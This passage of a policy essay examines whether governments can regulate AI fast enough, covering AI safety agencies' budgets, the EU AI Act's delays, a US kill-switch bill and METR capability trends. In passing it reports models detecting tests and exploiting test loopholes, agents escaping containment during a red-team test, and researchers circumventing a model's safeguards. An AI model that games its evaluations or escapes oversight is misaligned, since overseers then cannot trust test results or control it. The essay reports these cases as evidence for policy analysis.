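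Schiff thought the public might have a special influence on ethical questions, because ordinary people experience the harms, but found no sign of it. This result is uncertain, however. A 13% rise would matter if real, and Schiff accepts that the public could have some influence on ethical questions.

In these years, the share of Congress's AI messages that mentioned ethics grew from almost nothing to about half, while the share of public #AI posts that did so rose only from 5–6% to 8%. Members of Congress must have picked up much of their interest in ethics elsewhere. Schiff suggests that academics and civil society groups cared more about AI ethics than the average user of the hashtag, who was more interested in innovation. People who post under #AI are also a poor sample of the population.

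The 22.4% rise is also small in absolute terms, at about one and a half extra messages a week from the whole of Congress. Schiff warns that the link does not prove cause and effect, because an outside event that interested both groups could have produced it. He also cites a study of 100 policy topics by Barberá and colleagues, which found that the general public does not lead Congress's priorities. And a social media post is not a law, nor would Liu count it as a substantive response.

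The data end three years before ChatGPT's release, at a time when far fewer people had used general-purpose AI. The study is evidence that public interest in AI could attract some attention in Congress even then, but it is much weaker evidence that Congress learned what the public was worried about.

### What developers know and governments do not

The strongest support for premise 3 is that officials face a real shortage of technical knowledge. They can get many opinions about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), but a few companies hold most of the facts.

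A developer can study a new model before anyone outside the company knows it exists. After release, the developer can see how large numbers of customers use the model, while a government mainly sees the cases that become public. The developer also has reasons to be careful about what it discloses, since revealing an awkward test result could lead to a lawsuit or a new regulation.

*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) points out that different companies see only parts of the same AI system. A hospital that builds a scheduling tool on another company's model knows which patients missed their appointments but not how the model was trained, and the developer may never hear about the patients.

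Developers do not know everything about their own models either. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. Even a regulator with complete access to a developer's records would be uncertain about what the model can do.

### Staff and budgets of public AI bodies

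Governments have set up specialist bodies to narrow the gap. The EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have given theirs very different powers and resources.

The EU's AI Office has the legal power to evaluate general-purpose models, request information from their developers and impose sanctions, according to the European Commission. But its staff is small for the task. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the office employs more than 140 people, with more than 40 in its AI safety unit, most of whom have technical backgrounds, according to the news agency Agence Europe.

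The safety unit shares the work with a unit for regulation and compliance. The two had 71 people in August 2026, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, and the Commission expected about 40 more posts in 2027, which would bring the total to about 110. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Funded posts also take time to fill. Earlier, when the office had about 125 staff, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found that it still had no head of the safety unit and no lead scientific adviser.

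The US testing centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Official figures for its budget differ slightly. Congress provided $55 million for NIST's AI work, including $10 million for the centre, according to a letter from members of the House of Representatives, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the centre's funding at $11 million and the request for fiscal year 2027 at $28 million. The think tank IFP puts its operational budget at $15 million.

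Some of the centre's supporters want much more than any of these sums. Jay Obernolte, who sponsored a House bill that would provide $20 million a year, told NIST's leaders that the centre needs closer to $100 million (FedScoop, July 2026). Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, compares the centre's $10 million with the $2.1 billion that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) spends on overseeing drugs. The comparison exaggerates the shortfall somewhat, because the FDA decides whether companies may sell each product, while the centre tests AI models under voluntary arrangements.

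The centre has also lacked stable leadership. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre had no permanent head in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

The UK's AI Security Institute is much better funded, with £66 million a year (about $89 million) and more than 100 technical staff. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government announced another £120 million for it in October 2026. The institute is a research organisation that informs governments, and it gets access to models through agreements with their developers. The EU can demand information by law, which the UK cannot, but it has fewer specialists to interpret it.

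The British institute has also moved closer to the top of government. In July 2026 a minister said it would become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly. In November the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, whose office published the letter the next day. Such direct access may help with the attention bottleneck, though the Prime Minister still has to find time to act on what he reads.

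### Testing access and incident reports

Testing access lets a government check a developer's claims by examining the model directly. It often gets this access before the model's release, which gives it time to prepare for new capabilities. The US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased advanced models, according to NIST. The British institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to the annual report of the UK science department (DSIT, 2026). These counts do not measure how thorough the tests were, so they are not enough to determine which government knows more.

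The EU's AI Act leaves a gap in this access because it largely exempts research and testing before a model's release in Europe. Parekh (2026), summarizing *New York Times* reporting in *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights*, writes that a summer 2026 security breach involving an OpenAI model at Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, therefore fell into a grey area. A US bill that Kornbluh describes would address a similar problem by having government-assigned testers check models before developers use them widely inside their own companies.

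Test results can also fail to leave the office that produced them. The US centre stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems, and in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why, ABC News reports. The same article says officials at the centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear this will let politics influence the findings, while others think it could bring the centre more prominence and money. The White House might then learn more from the tests while Congress and the public learn less.

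A test examines a model under chosen conditions, so it can miss problems that appear only in use. Incident reports can reveal some of these problems. Suppose three developers each find one case in which an AI system copied a customer's passwords without permission. Each company may dismiss its case as a fluke, but an agency that receives all three reports can see a pattern and warn the other developers.

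Governments have only begun to build systems for collecting reports of AI incidents. In March 2026 the British government faced a parliamentary question about how the AI Security Institute receives systematic information on AI incidents in critical national infrastructure (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In the United States, Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have proposed requiring AI companies to report safety incidents (Kornbluh).

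A reporting duty could easily recreate the attention bottleneck inside the agency that receives the reports. By September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which AI systems had done things that nobody asked for, according to Parekh. If the companies forwarded 20,000 of them and each took 15 minutes to read, reading them all would take 5,000 hours. Forty people, about as many as work in the EU's safety unit, would have to read full-time for more than three weeks. An agency could ask for serious incidents only, but it would miss minor ones that might have revealed a pattern early.

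## Complicated problems: what is lost when an argument spreads

Forty people can divide 20,000 incident reports among themselves because each report makes sense on its own, but a complicated argument is harder to divide because its parts affect one another. Whether a model's safety tests are good enough, for example, depends on who will use the model, what tools they will connect it to and how quickly the developer could withdraw it. A problem with *n* parts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of parts that might interact. A few colleagues could go through the 10 pairs in a five-part problem in an afternoon, but a problem with twenty parts has 190 pairs.

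The same formula gives the number of pairs of people who may understand a problem differently. Four people form 6 pairs and can clear up misunderstandings in conversation. A hundred people form 4,950 pairs, so they have to rely mostly on documents and speeches, and a confused reader cannot interrupt the author.

### "You Get About Five Words"

In *You Get About Five Words* (2019), Raymond Arnold, who writes on the online forum LessWrong, argues that when more people have to coordinate, they can share less detail.

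| People who must coordinate | What they can share |
|---|---|
| Up to 4 | Long conversations, up to 4.3 million words a year |
| 10 | A few books, perhaps 200,000 words |
| 100 | Several blog posts, or a book's worth if they like reading |
| 1,000 | One blog post |
| Thousands | About five words |

The 4.3 million figure comes from speaking 100 words a minute for three hours every working day. The others are rougher, and Arnold warns at the start that all the numbers are "made up and/or sketchily sourced". He gives no calculation for the steepest drop, from a blog post to five words.

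Arnold returned to the subject in *You get about.… how many words exactly?* (2026), attributing the limit to working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once. He estimates that it holds about five "chunks", or familiar units, and notes that research estimates range from four to seven. People with no particular reason to listen give a message only a moment's attention, so it has to fit into those chunks. They shorten it again when they pass it on, to make room for a point of their own. In Arnold's example, "ML-based superintelligence would kill everyone" becomes "AI will kill us" and then "AI doom".

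Daniel Filan, who reviewed the original essay, objected that it does not show why the limit should be five words rather than ten, or whether it applies to hundreds of people or millions. He also asked whether a chunk can be larger than a word, and Arnold agreed that if so, people can take in more than five words. For anyone who follows housing politics, "yes in my backyard" is a single chunk, so the limit depends on what listeners already know. A health minister could easily remember "clinical trials for AI models", along with much of what a clinical trial involves.

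A few words can also persuade people to read many more. A commenter on another copy of the essay, *You have about Five Words*, guessed that at least 1,000 people in the effective altruism movement had a book's worth of reading in common. But those people chose to read it, and most voters will never read a book about AI policy.

Nobody in these exchanges ran an experiment, so Arnold's numbers should not count as evidence in the argument about AI. The general tendency is easier to believe. One reader of the 2026 post gives the example of a Catalan protest song about overthrowing oppressors. The Polish version added a warning that people can use the language of liberation to oppress others. Polish protesters took up the song but largely skipped the warning, which frustrated the Polish version's author.

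### One argument, shortened three times

Many AI safety researchers believe that a model can pass its safety tests and still behave badly in use. The full argument has several parts.

Testers can try only a small sample of what users will ask for. If a model fails dangerously once in 10,000 tasks and testers give it 1,000 tasks, they have a 90% chance of seeing no failures. After release, the same model would fail about 100 times a day if it handled a million tasks a day. This assumes that the test tasks resemble real ones, and if they don't, a clean result is even weaker evidence of safety.

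The model may also detect that it is being tested, which Bengio and colleagues report is becoming more common. This is harmless unless the model behaves worse outside tests, and researchers do not know how often that happens. Finally, developers and users can change the system after testing, for instance by connecting it to a company's email.

Tests can still be useful. Suppose that 10 models in 100 are dangerous, and that the tests catch 8 of those 10 and never fail a safe model. The 92 models that pass include 2 dangerous ones, so passing lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 2%.

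A one-page briefing could give the three reasons, explain that passing a safety test still lowers the risk, and advise the government to monitor models after release. A one-sentence version might be "AI models can pass safety tests and still behave badly in use," and a slogan might be "Safety tests don't work."

| Part of the full argument | Page | Sentence | Slogan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some models that pass are still dangerous | Kept | Kept | Implied |
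| The three reasons | Kept | Lost | Lost |
| Passing a test lowers the risk | Kept | Lost | Contradicted |
| Governments should also monitor models in use | Kept | Lost | Lost |
| Nobody knows how often this happens | Perhaps a clause | Only the word "can" | Lost |
| The figures assume that test tasks resemble real ones | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| A model can notice a test without behaving worse elsewhere | Lost | Lost | Lost |

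A minister who read the full argument might pay for monitoring and incident reports as well as tests, but might close the testing institute if they knew only the slogan. Closing it would be the opposite of what most people who make the full argument want.

### Short public statements about AI risk

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, called in a 22-word statement for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement included no probability of extinction and no proposed measures, so people who disagreed about both could sign it.

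Hinton and Bengio also supported a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, which usually means AI far more capable than people. The call sets two conditions for lifting the ban, "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely and "strong public buy-in", but doesn't say who would decide whether they had been met. A March 2026 draft bill on data centres (U.S. Senate, 2026) quotes both conditions in full, so they survived at least one retelling.

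The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, is more complicated than the single button its name suggests. It covers systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, and only if the company earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. An agency would update these definitions annually. Companies would have to be able to suspend individual accounts as well as shut a system down, and the agency would have to consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing the system or disabling one capability.

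The bill also leaves out incidents that happen during "red-teaming or other structured testing". That exemption might apply to the Hugging Face breach, which began in an internal OpenAI test and became news days before the sponsors introduced the bill. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so lawyers could argue that the exemption ended when the agents escaped. Someone who heard only "kill switch" would probably assume that the bill covered the breach.

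A slogan can also sound narrower than the bill it stands for. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines the term to include systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion piece, adds that the bill would outlaw any system with at least one of six "precursor" traits. One is the capacity to automate AI research, which the sponsors say today's models already have. Casar later summed up a narrower plan as "Ban RSI", short for recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI. The September bill uses that term once, without defining it.

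Retelling can distort a proposal within hours. The announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders distinguished a permanent ban on superintelligence from a temporary pause on "advanced" AI development. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, reproduces a post on X claiming that the bill would pause all AI development in the United States. That post had 309,000 views when he copied it, while Sanders's own post, which kept the word "advanced", had 111,000.

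Marcus opposes the bill as too broad and prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre, which would let developers build more capable systems once they had shown an independent authority that they could control those systems. Aguirre's version is about 60 words long, which is easily short enough for a law but too long for most people to repeat from memory.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Losing detail does the most damage when different cases need different responses. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), put this in general terms in 1956. His law of requisite variety holds that a regulator needs at least as many distinct responses as there are disturbances to counter. With *D* disturbances and *R* responses,

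number of different outcomes ≥ *D* / *R*

The formula assumes that no response turns two different disturbances into the same outcome. Under that assumption, an agency with three responses to twelve kinds of AI incident will end up with at least four different outcomes. The agency can use each response to get the outcome it wants for only one kind of incident, so it can deal properly with at most three kinds.

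The US government faced a similar problem in June 2026. Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model, and the Commerce Department responded with export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Representative Ted Lieu, who sponsored the kill switch bill, says the government has no options between doing nothing and a shutdown with worldwide effects, and he presents the bill's milder steps as a way to fill that gap.

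However, Ashby's assumption often doesn't hold for legislation, because one rule can prevent many kinds of harm. Shutting a model down, for example, stops almost any misbehaviour by that model, provided that nobody else has a copy. But shutdowns all have the same outcome only if the government ignores their side effects. Shutting down a model that hospitals rely on could lead to deaths, which is far worse than the nuisance of losing one that writes advertisements. A government that cares about these side effects therefore needs more than one response.

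The statute does not have to list all of those responses. A law that makes developers pay for the harm they cause gives them a reason to find their own precautions, and courts can fit the penalty to the case. Governments can also reduce the number of disturbances, for example by keeping AI systems out of certain networks. Ashby's law is therefore a poor argument against short laws, though a better one against giving an agency only one or two powers. An agency with many powers would still need to know which kind of incident it was facing.

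### How AI became a partisan issue

Details can also reduce support for a proposal. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) examined how this happened in US state legislatures. In December 2021 they invited 7,355 state legislators to take a survey about AI, and 129 offices in 44 states replied. They also studied four cases of AI regulation that states enacted between 2019 and 2022, using votes, testimony and debates to see when legislators split along party lines.

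The two parties agreed on general questions. Among respondents, 65% preferred to start regulating AI now, with no significant difference between the parties, and 73% considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. The parties disagreed more about methods, with 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans choosing formal government regulation. On police use of AI, 51% of Democrats thought the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 18% of Republicans.

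The case studies show a similar pattern. The table lists the Illinois law and its later amendment separately.

| Measure | Main requirement | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho 2019, risk scores for defendants awaiting trial | Open the tools to public inspection | Unanimous |
| Illinois 2019, AI analysis of job interviews | Tell candidates and get their consent | Bipartisan |
| Illinois 2021, amendment to the hiring law | Report the race of applicants and hires | Some Republicans opposed |
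| Colorado 2021, insurance pricing | Insurers test their own systems and report | Party-line |
| Colorado 2022, facial recognition | Pause purchases by police and schools | Some Republicans in favour |

The Idaho bill originally required proof that the tools were free from bias. When opponents denied that the tools were biased, its Republican sponsor settled for requiring transparency, and the amended bill passed both chambers. A trade group for bail insurers, whose business the tools threatened, helped draft the bill. In Illinois, legislators of both parties agreed to require that job candidates be informed, but the agreement weakened two years later over figures on race. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that such agreement is often a "pseudo-consensus", in which Democrats may accept a weak rule as a first step while Republicans may accept it to prevent stronger ones.

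The facial recognition law was stricter than the insurance law, yet it won Republican votes. Six academics supported it, and the companies that opposed it had little help from the police and other users of the technology. The amount of detail therefore does not explain the votes by itself. Proposals split the parties mainly when they touched an existing dispute, such as the one over racial discrimination.

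Only about 2% of the legislators responded to the study, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI. The case studies leave out bills that failed, where party conflict may have been strongest. The data also end before ChatGPT made AI familiar to most voters. Jacobson and colleagues think the period of easy cooperation has been ending since then, but they base this on other research and recent events.

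More recent evidence suggests that the parties have not fully divided. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. It starts by observing that AI has not become a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies, and concludes that politicising AI makes people harder to mobilise. The kill switch bill also has a Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, who wants AI to keep advancing.

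### Why simple messages can still work

Jacobson and colleagues consider vagueness a possible strategy for getting regulation started, because it lets people cooperate without settling every disagreement. Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, share little politically, but they have joined in opposing data centres, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). But when someone has to write the rules, a coalition that agrees only on "slow down AI" may break up over which models to slow and for how long. It may still achieve more than a coalition that insists on a complete plan and is ignored.

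A campaign can also keep its message simple and leave the detail to experts. Most people could understand the public message behind the 1987 Montreal Protocol, that certain chemicals in spray cans and refrigerators were destroying the ozone layer. Expert panels handled the technical detail, and governments could tighten limits on the listed chemicals without ratifying a new treaty each time. The smallpox campaign had an even simpler goal, to eradicate the disease. Health workers came to rely less on mass vaccination and more on finding each outbreak and vaccinating the people around it, and the public did not need to follow the debate over methods.

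These cases weaken premise 3, since the people who approve a policy need not understand all of it. But somebody has to be responsible for the missing detail. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also had a simple message, a ban on an entire class of weapons, but governments created no body to inspect laboratories. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years.

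The kill switch bill partly follows the Montreal model, since it requires the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to write the detailed rules within 90 days and revise them every year. But the ozone negotiators had an easier job because they could list the harmful chemicals and measure them in the air. The agency would have to decide what counts as a loss of control over an AI system and then recognise it when it happened.

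## How long rules take, set against the pace of AI

The kill switch bill would allow 90 days to write the detailed rules, which would be remarkably fast for a US agency. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, studied 16 federal rules and found that agencies took about four years on average to finish them. The quickest took about one year and the slowest nearly 14. Figures like these are the main support for premise 2, that large institutions usually take years to respond. How much they support it depends on which part of a response they measure and how much AI changes in the meantime.

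### The pacing problem

The idea behind the pacing problem is older than the term. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma: nobody can foresee a new technology's harms well enough to regulate it, but once the harms are plain, so many people and firms depend on the technology that changing it is difficult. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) applies this dilemma to AI. The American writer Larry Downes argued in 2009 that technology changes exponentially while law changes in small steps.

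The legal scholar Gary Marchant made "pacing problem" a standard term with a 2011 book on the growing gap between new technologies and their oversight. Tekla Emborg quotes his description of "successive waves of technical change" washing over societies in *The EU's Pacing Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Marchant gave two reasons for the gap: lawmakers write rules for current technology as if it would stay the same, and legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower at revising them.

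Even a carefully drafted law can fail to anticipate new technology. Congress tried to write the US Copyright Act of 1976 to fit any technology, but home video recorders and later digital streaming still led to disputes that lawmakers had not foreseen, according to the law paper *Law Proofing the Future* (2026).

The same paper warns that legislators who feel they must respond to each new abuse may ban what general law already prohibits. Fraud, for example, is illegal whether or not the fraudster used voice-cloning software. A new technology therefore creates a pacing problem only when it enables harm that existing law does not cover or cannot be enforced against.

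### How long laws, standards and treaties take

Published figures for different kinds of rule start and stop at different points, so the table states what each one counts.

| Kind of rule | Time taken | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| EU laws agreed at first reading, 2014–2019 | About 18 months on average | Commission's proposal to signature |
| US statutes | Less than 2 years | Introduction of the successful bill to the president's signature |
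| US agency rules (the 16 in GAO's study) | About 4 years on average | Start of the agency's work to the final rule |
| US workplace safety standards, 1981–2010 | More than 7 years on average | Start of the agency's work to the final standard |
| International technical standards | About 3 years | First proposal to publication |
| International standard on AI risk management | 4 to 5 years | Development of the standard |
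| Council of Europe convention on AI | About 2 years | First negotiating meeting to agreed text |
| UN Convention on the Law of the Sea | 9 years, then 12 more | Start of negotiations to signature, then to entry into force |

The EU average comes from European Parliament statistics, and the workplace safety figure comes from another GAO study, published in 2012. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) gives three years as the usual time to develop a standard. The longer figure for AI risk management comes from Chris Meserole, head of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, who thought it far too long. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), published by ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, reports his remark but did not measure the time independently.

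The figure for US statutes is short because bills that have not passed lapse when each two-year Congress ends, and their sponsors have to start again with a new bill. The figure also leaves out nearly all attempts, since only about 2% of bills become law. Congress passed its main law on toxic chemicals in 1976 and did not overhaul it until 2016. The bill that did so took 13 months, and a table like this one would record only those months of the forty-year wait.

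The figures understate response time because they all exclude the time before formal work began, and most stop before anyone has to obey the rule.

The GAO figures may, however, overstate how long a typical rule takes, because the auditors picked a few important rules, which attract opposition. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied decades of ordinary rules from the Interior Department and found only weak evidence that procedural requirements delayed them.

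### The EU AI Act, from proposal to postponement

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted uses of AI by risk, banning a few and placing heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applications or deciding who gets credit. Emborg points out that it did not define general-purpose AI and covered only systems designed for specific purposes.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 19 months after the European Commission proposed the AI Act. The same program could sort job applications, draft a will and explain chemistry, so it did not fit a law organised by intended use. The member states agreed their position on the Act the following week and left most of the detail on general-purpose systems for later. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed duties for the models underneath such systems. Negotiators were still arguing over the most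 powerful models days before they reached a deal in December 2023. The final Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024.

The EU AI Act's first bans applied from February 2025. Developers of general-purpose models had no specific EU duties for those models until the Act's rules for them applied in August 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT's release. The Commission could not fine developers for breaking those rules until August 2026, 44 months after the release.

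The high-risk duties were due in August 2026, but most of the technical standards that companies needed were missing. A company that follows a "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to comply with the Act. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force. The bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and then a new one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and were still working on the rest.

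The Commission responded on 19 November 2025 with a bill, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that proposed changing the dates. According to Digital Policy Alert, Parliament and the member states reached a deal on 7 May 2026 and formally approved it in June, and the changes took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties would have started. The Omnibus postponed the duties for listed uses, such as recruitment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch (2026). For AI built into products that already have safety rules, such as machinery, it postponed them from August 2027 to August 2028.

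The postponement did not satisfy those who think the Act's requirements for companies are too strict. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and writes that Brussels only gained more time.

The duties for recruitment and similar uses are now due to begin 79 months after the Act was proposed. About 39 of those months fall before the Act entered into force and 40 after, so legislators account for only about half of the delay. The rest is the time that the Act gave companies and authorities to prepare, plus the 16 months that the EU added when the technical standards were late. Faster voting in parliament would not produce those standards.

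*The closing window for AI governance*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, cites the Act's passage, which took over three years, as an example of governments failing to keep up, and predicts that the Act will be hard to amend. The Omnibus is evidence against that prediction, at least for simple changes. The Act took about 38 months to go from Commission proposal to signed law, twice the EU average. The Omnibus took less than eight, although the same institutions had to agree. Its final text dates from 8 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas. But most of the Omnibus's effect came from changing dates, which are much easier to agree on than what makes a recruitment system safe.

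### Sixteen months at METR's pace

A delay of 16 months matters more if AI changes a great deal during it. The best-known measure of that change is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, publishes the main estimates. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of November 2026, estimates that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

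If something doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it has grown by a factor of

2^(*t*/*d*)

A postponement of 16 months gives a *t*/*d* of 16/3.6, or about 4.4 doublings, which is a factor of about 22. METR found that the best public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours. If the same trend continued for another 16 months, they would complete tasks of nearly 600 hours, or about 15 working weeks.

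Small differences in the doubling time make large differences to this result. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a doubling time for each of three starting dates. The table applies these three doubling times and the November estimate to the 16 months.

| METR's estimate | Doubling time | Growth over 16 months |
|---|---|---|
| Trend since 2019 | 196 days | About 6 times |
| Trend since 2023 | 131 days | About 13 times |
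| Trend since 2024 | 89 days | About 45 times |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months (about 110 days) | About 22 times |

The doubling time also depends on the choice of test tasks. For the trend since 2023, it was 165 days with METR's previous set of tasks and 131 days with the new set. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, although the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 10% error in the 3.6-month doubling time would put the growth between 16 and 31 times.

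AI was plainly moving more slowly when the EU was drafting the Act, so the November figure doesn't fit those years. It would imply growth of about 2,000 times between April 2021 and August 2024. METR's long-run trend implies about 70 times, which is still a lot for one legislative procedure.

METR measured a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, the month when the duties for general-purpose models began, and had a horizon of 214 minutes, about 61 times as long.

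That figure probably exaggerates the progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to examine how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes a person. Difficulty is nearly constant between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a 20-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI than a 3-minute one. Much of the 61-fold growth took place in this range. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of task length, so a 22-fold increase from today's level would be a bigger achievement than a 22-fold increase from two minutes.

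Time horizons are measured mainly on software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, so a roughly 22-fold increase does not mean that AI becomes 22 times as capable at everything, or 22 times as dangerous. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can score. METR has found that AI systems do worse on messier tasks, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

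Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such benchmarks with data from inside OpenAI and Google. Naam finds that benchmark-based estimates of the task length models can complete 80% of the time are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If Naam is right, the growth that matters to a regulator over 16 months could be well below 22-fold.

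Comparing METR's figure with this particular delay is also problematic because the Omnibus postponed duties for uses such as recruitment and credit but left the duties for general-purpose models in place. A model's ability to finish much longer programming jobs doesn't make it more likely to reject a job applicant unfairly. The delay may still do more harm if employers hand such a model whole hiring decisions that they used to delegate only in part. But people who fear that the most capable models will do catastrophic harm have more reason to look at how well the EU enforces the duties already in force, because those duties are meant for such models.

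### Rules that arrived quickly

Governments have sometimes acted on AI within months, or even days. On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' chat titles and payment details. Ten days later, and four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked access from Italy, then restored it on 28 April after adding an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. The authority could act without an AI law because the EU's general data protection law already let it issue urgent orders. Its full investigation of OpenAI, however, ran until late 2024.

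The US Commerce Department used existing powers in a similar way to restrict access to AI chips. Chinese companies that could not import advanced Nvidia chips had been using them through data centres in other countries. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to such companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule is an interim final rule, which binds people before the public has commented on it. Agencies must normally consult the public first, but Congress exempted export controls from that requirement.

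Although the procedure was fast, the department took at least three years to deal with a problem it knew about. It had asked for comments on remote access to chips as early as October 2023. Counting only the last step would greatly understate the delay.

The EU's ban on "nudification" apps, which turn photographs of real people into fake nudes, is more surprising because it needed new legislation. Around the start of 2026, users of the chatbot Grok produced large numbers of sexualised images of women on the social network X. The Commission's Omnibus proposal, published a few weeks earlier, did not contain a ban. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its amendments on 26 March, and one of its negotiators says in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* that the ban was a key part of its negotiating position. The ban, which also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, started to apply on 2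 December, little more than eight months after Parliament adopted its amendments (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

Two things made this possible. Legislators added the ban to the Omnibus, a bill already in progress that they wanted to finish before the high-risk duties started on 2 August. The AI Act also already had a list of prohibited practices, so they only had to add a ninth item, as the European Commission's *AI Act* page shows. A separate bill would have had to wait behind other legislation, and several US bills on AI stalled in 2026. It is too early to know whether the ban works, since it has applied for only a few days and many of these apps operate from outside the EU.

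In all three cases officials built on an existing legal power or a bill already on its way to a vote. They also told companies to stop doing something, and a ban is quicker to write than a rule about how to do something well. People could tell what a nudification app was without a harmonised standard. The high-risk duties, by contrast, require companies to manage risks and use suitable data, and companies cannot know whether they have done enough until someone defines what is sufficient.

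The number of people who had to agree seems to matter less. One authority in Italy and one department in the United States could each act alone, but the nudification ban needed the consent of Parliament and a large majority of member states. They agreed quickly because hardly anyone wanted to defend the apps. This fits Tsebelis's point that veto players' preferences matter at least as much as their number.

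These are hand-picked successes, so they don't show how often governments act quickly. They also depended on slow earlier work. The data protection law behind Italy's order took more than four years to pass and began to apply only two years after that. Premise 2 is therefore more accurate as a claim about new powers and requirements, which usually take years. Officials can use an existing power within days if it covers the problem. For a risk that no existing power covers, the longer figures in the table are the better guide.

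### What European experts expected

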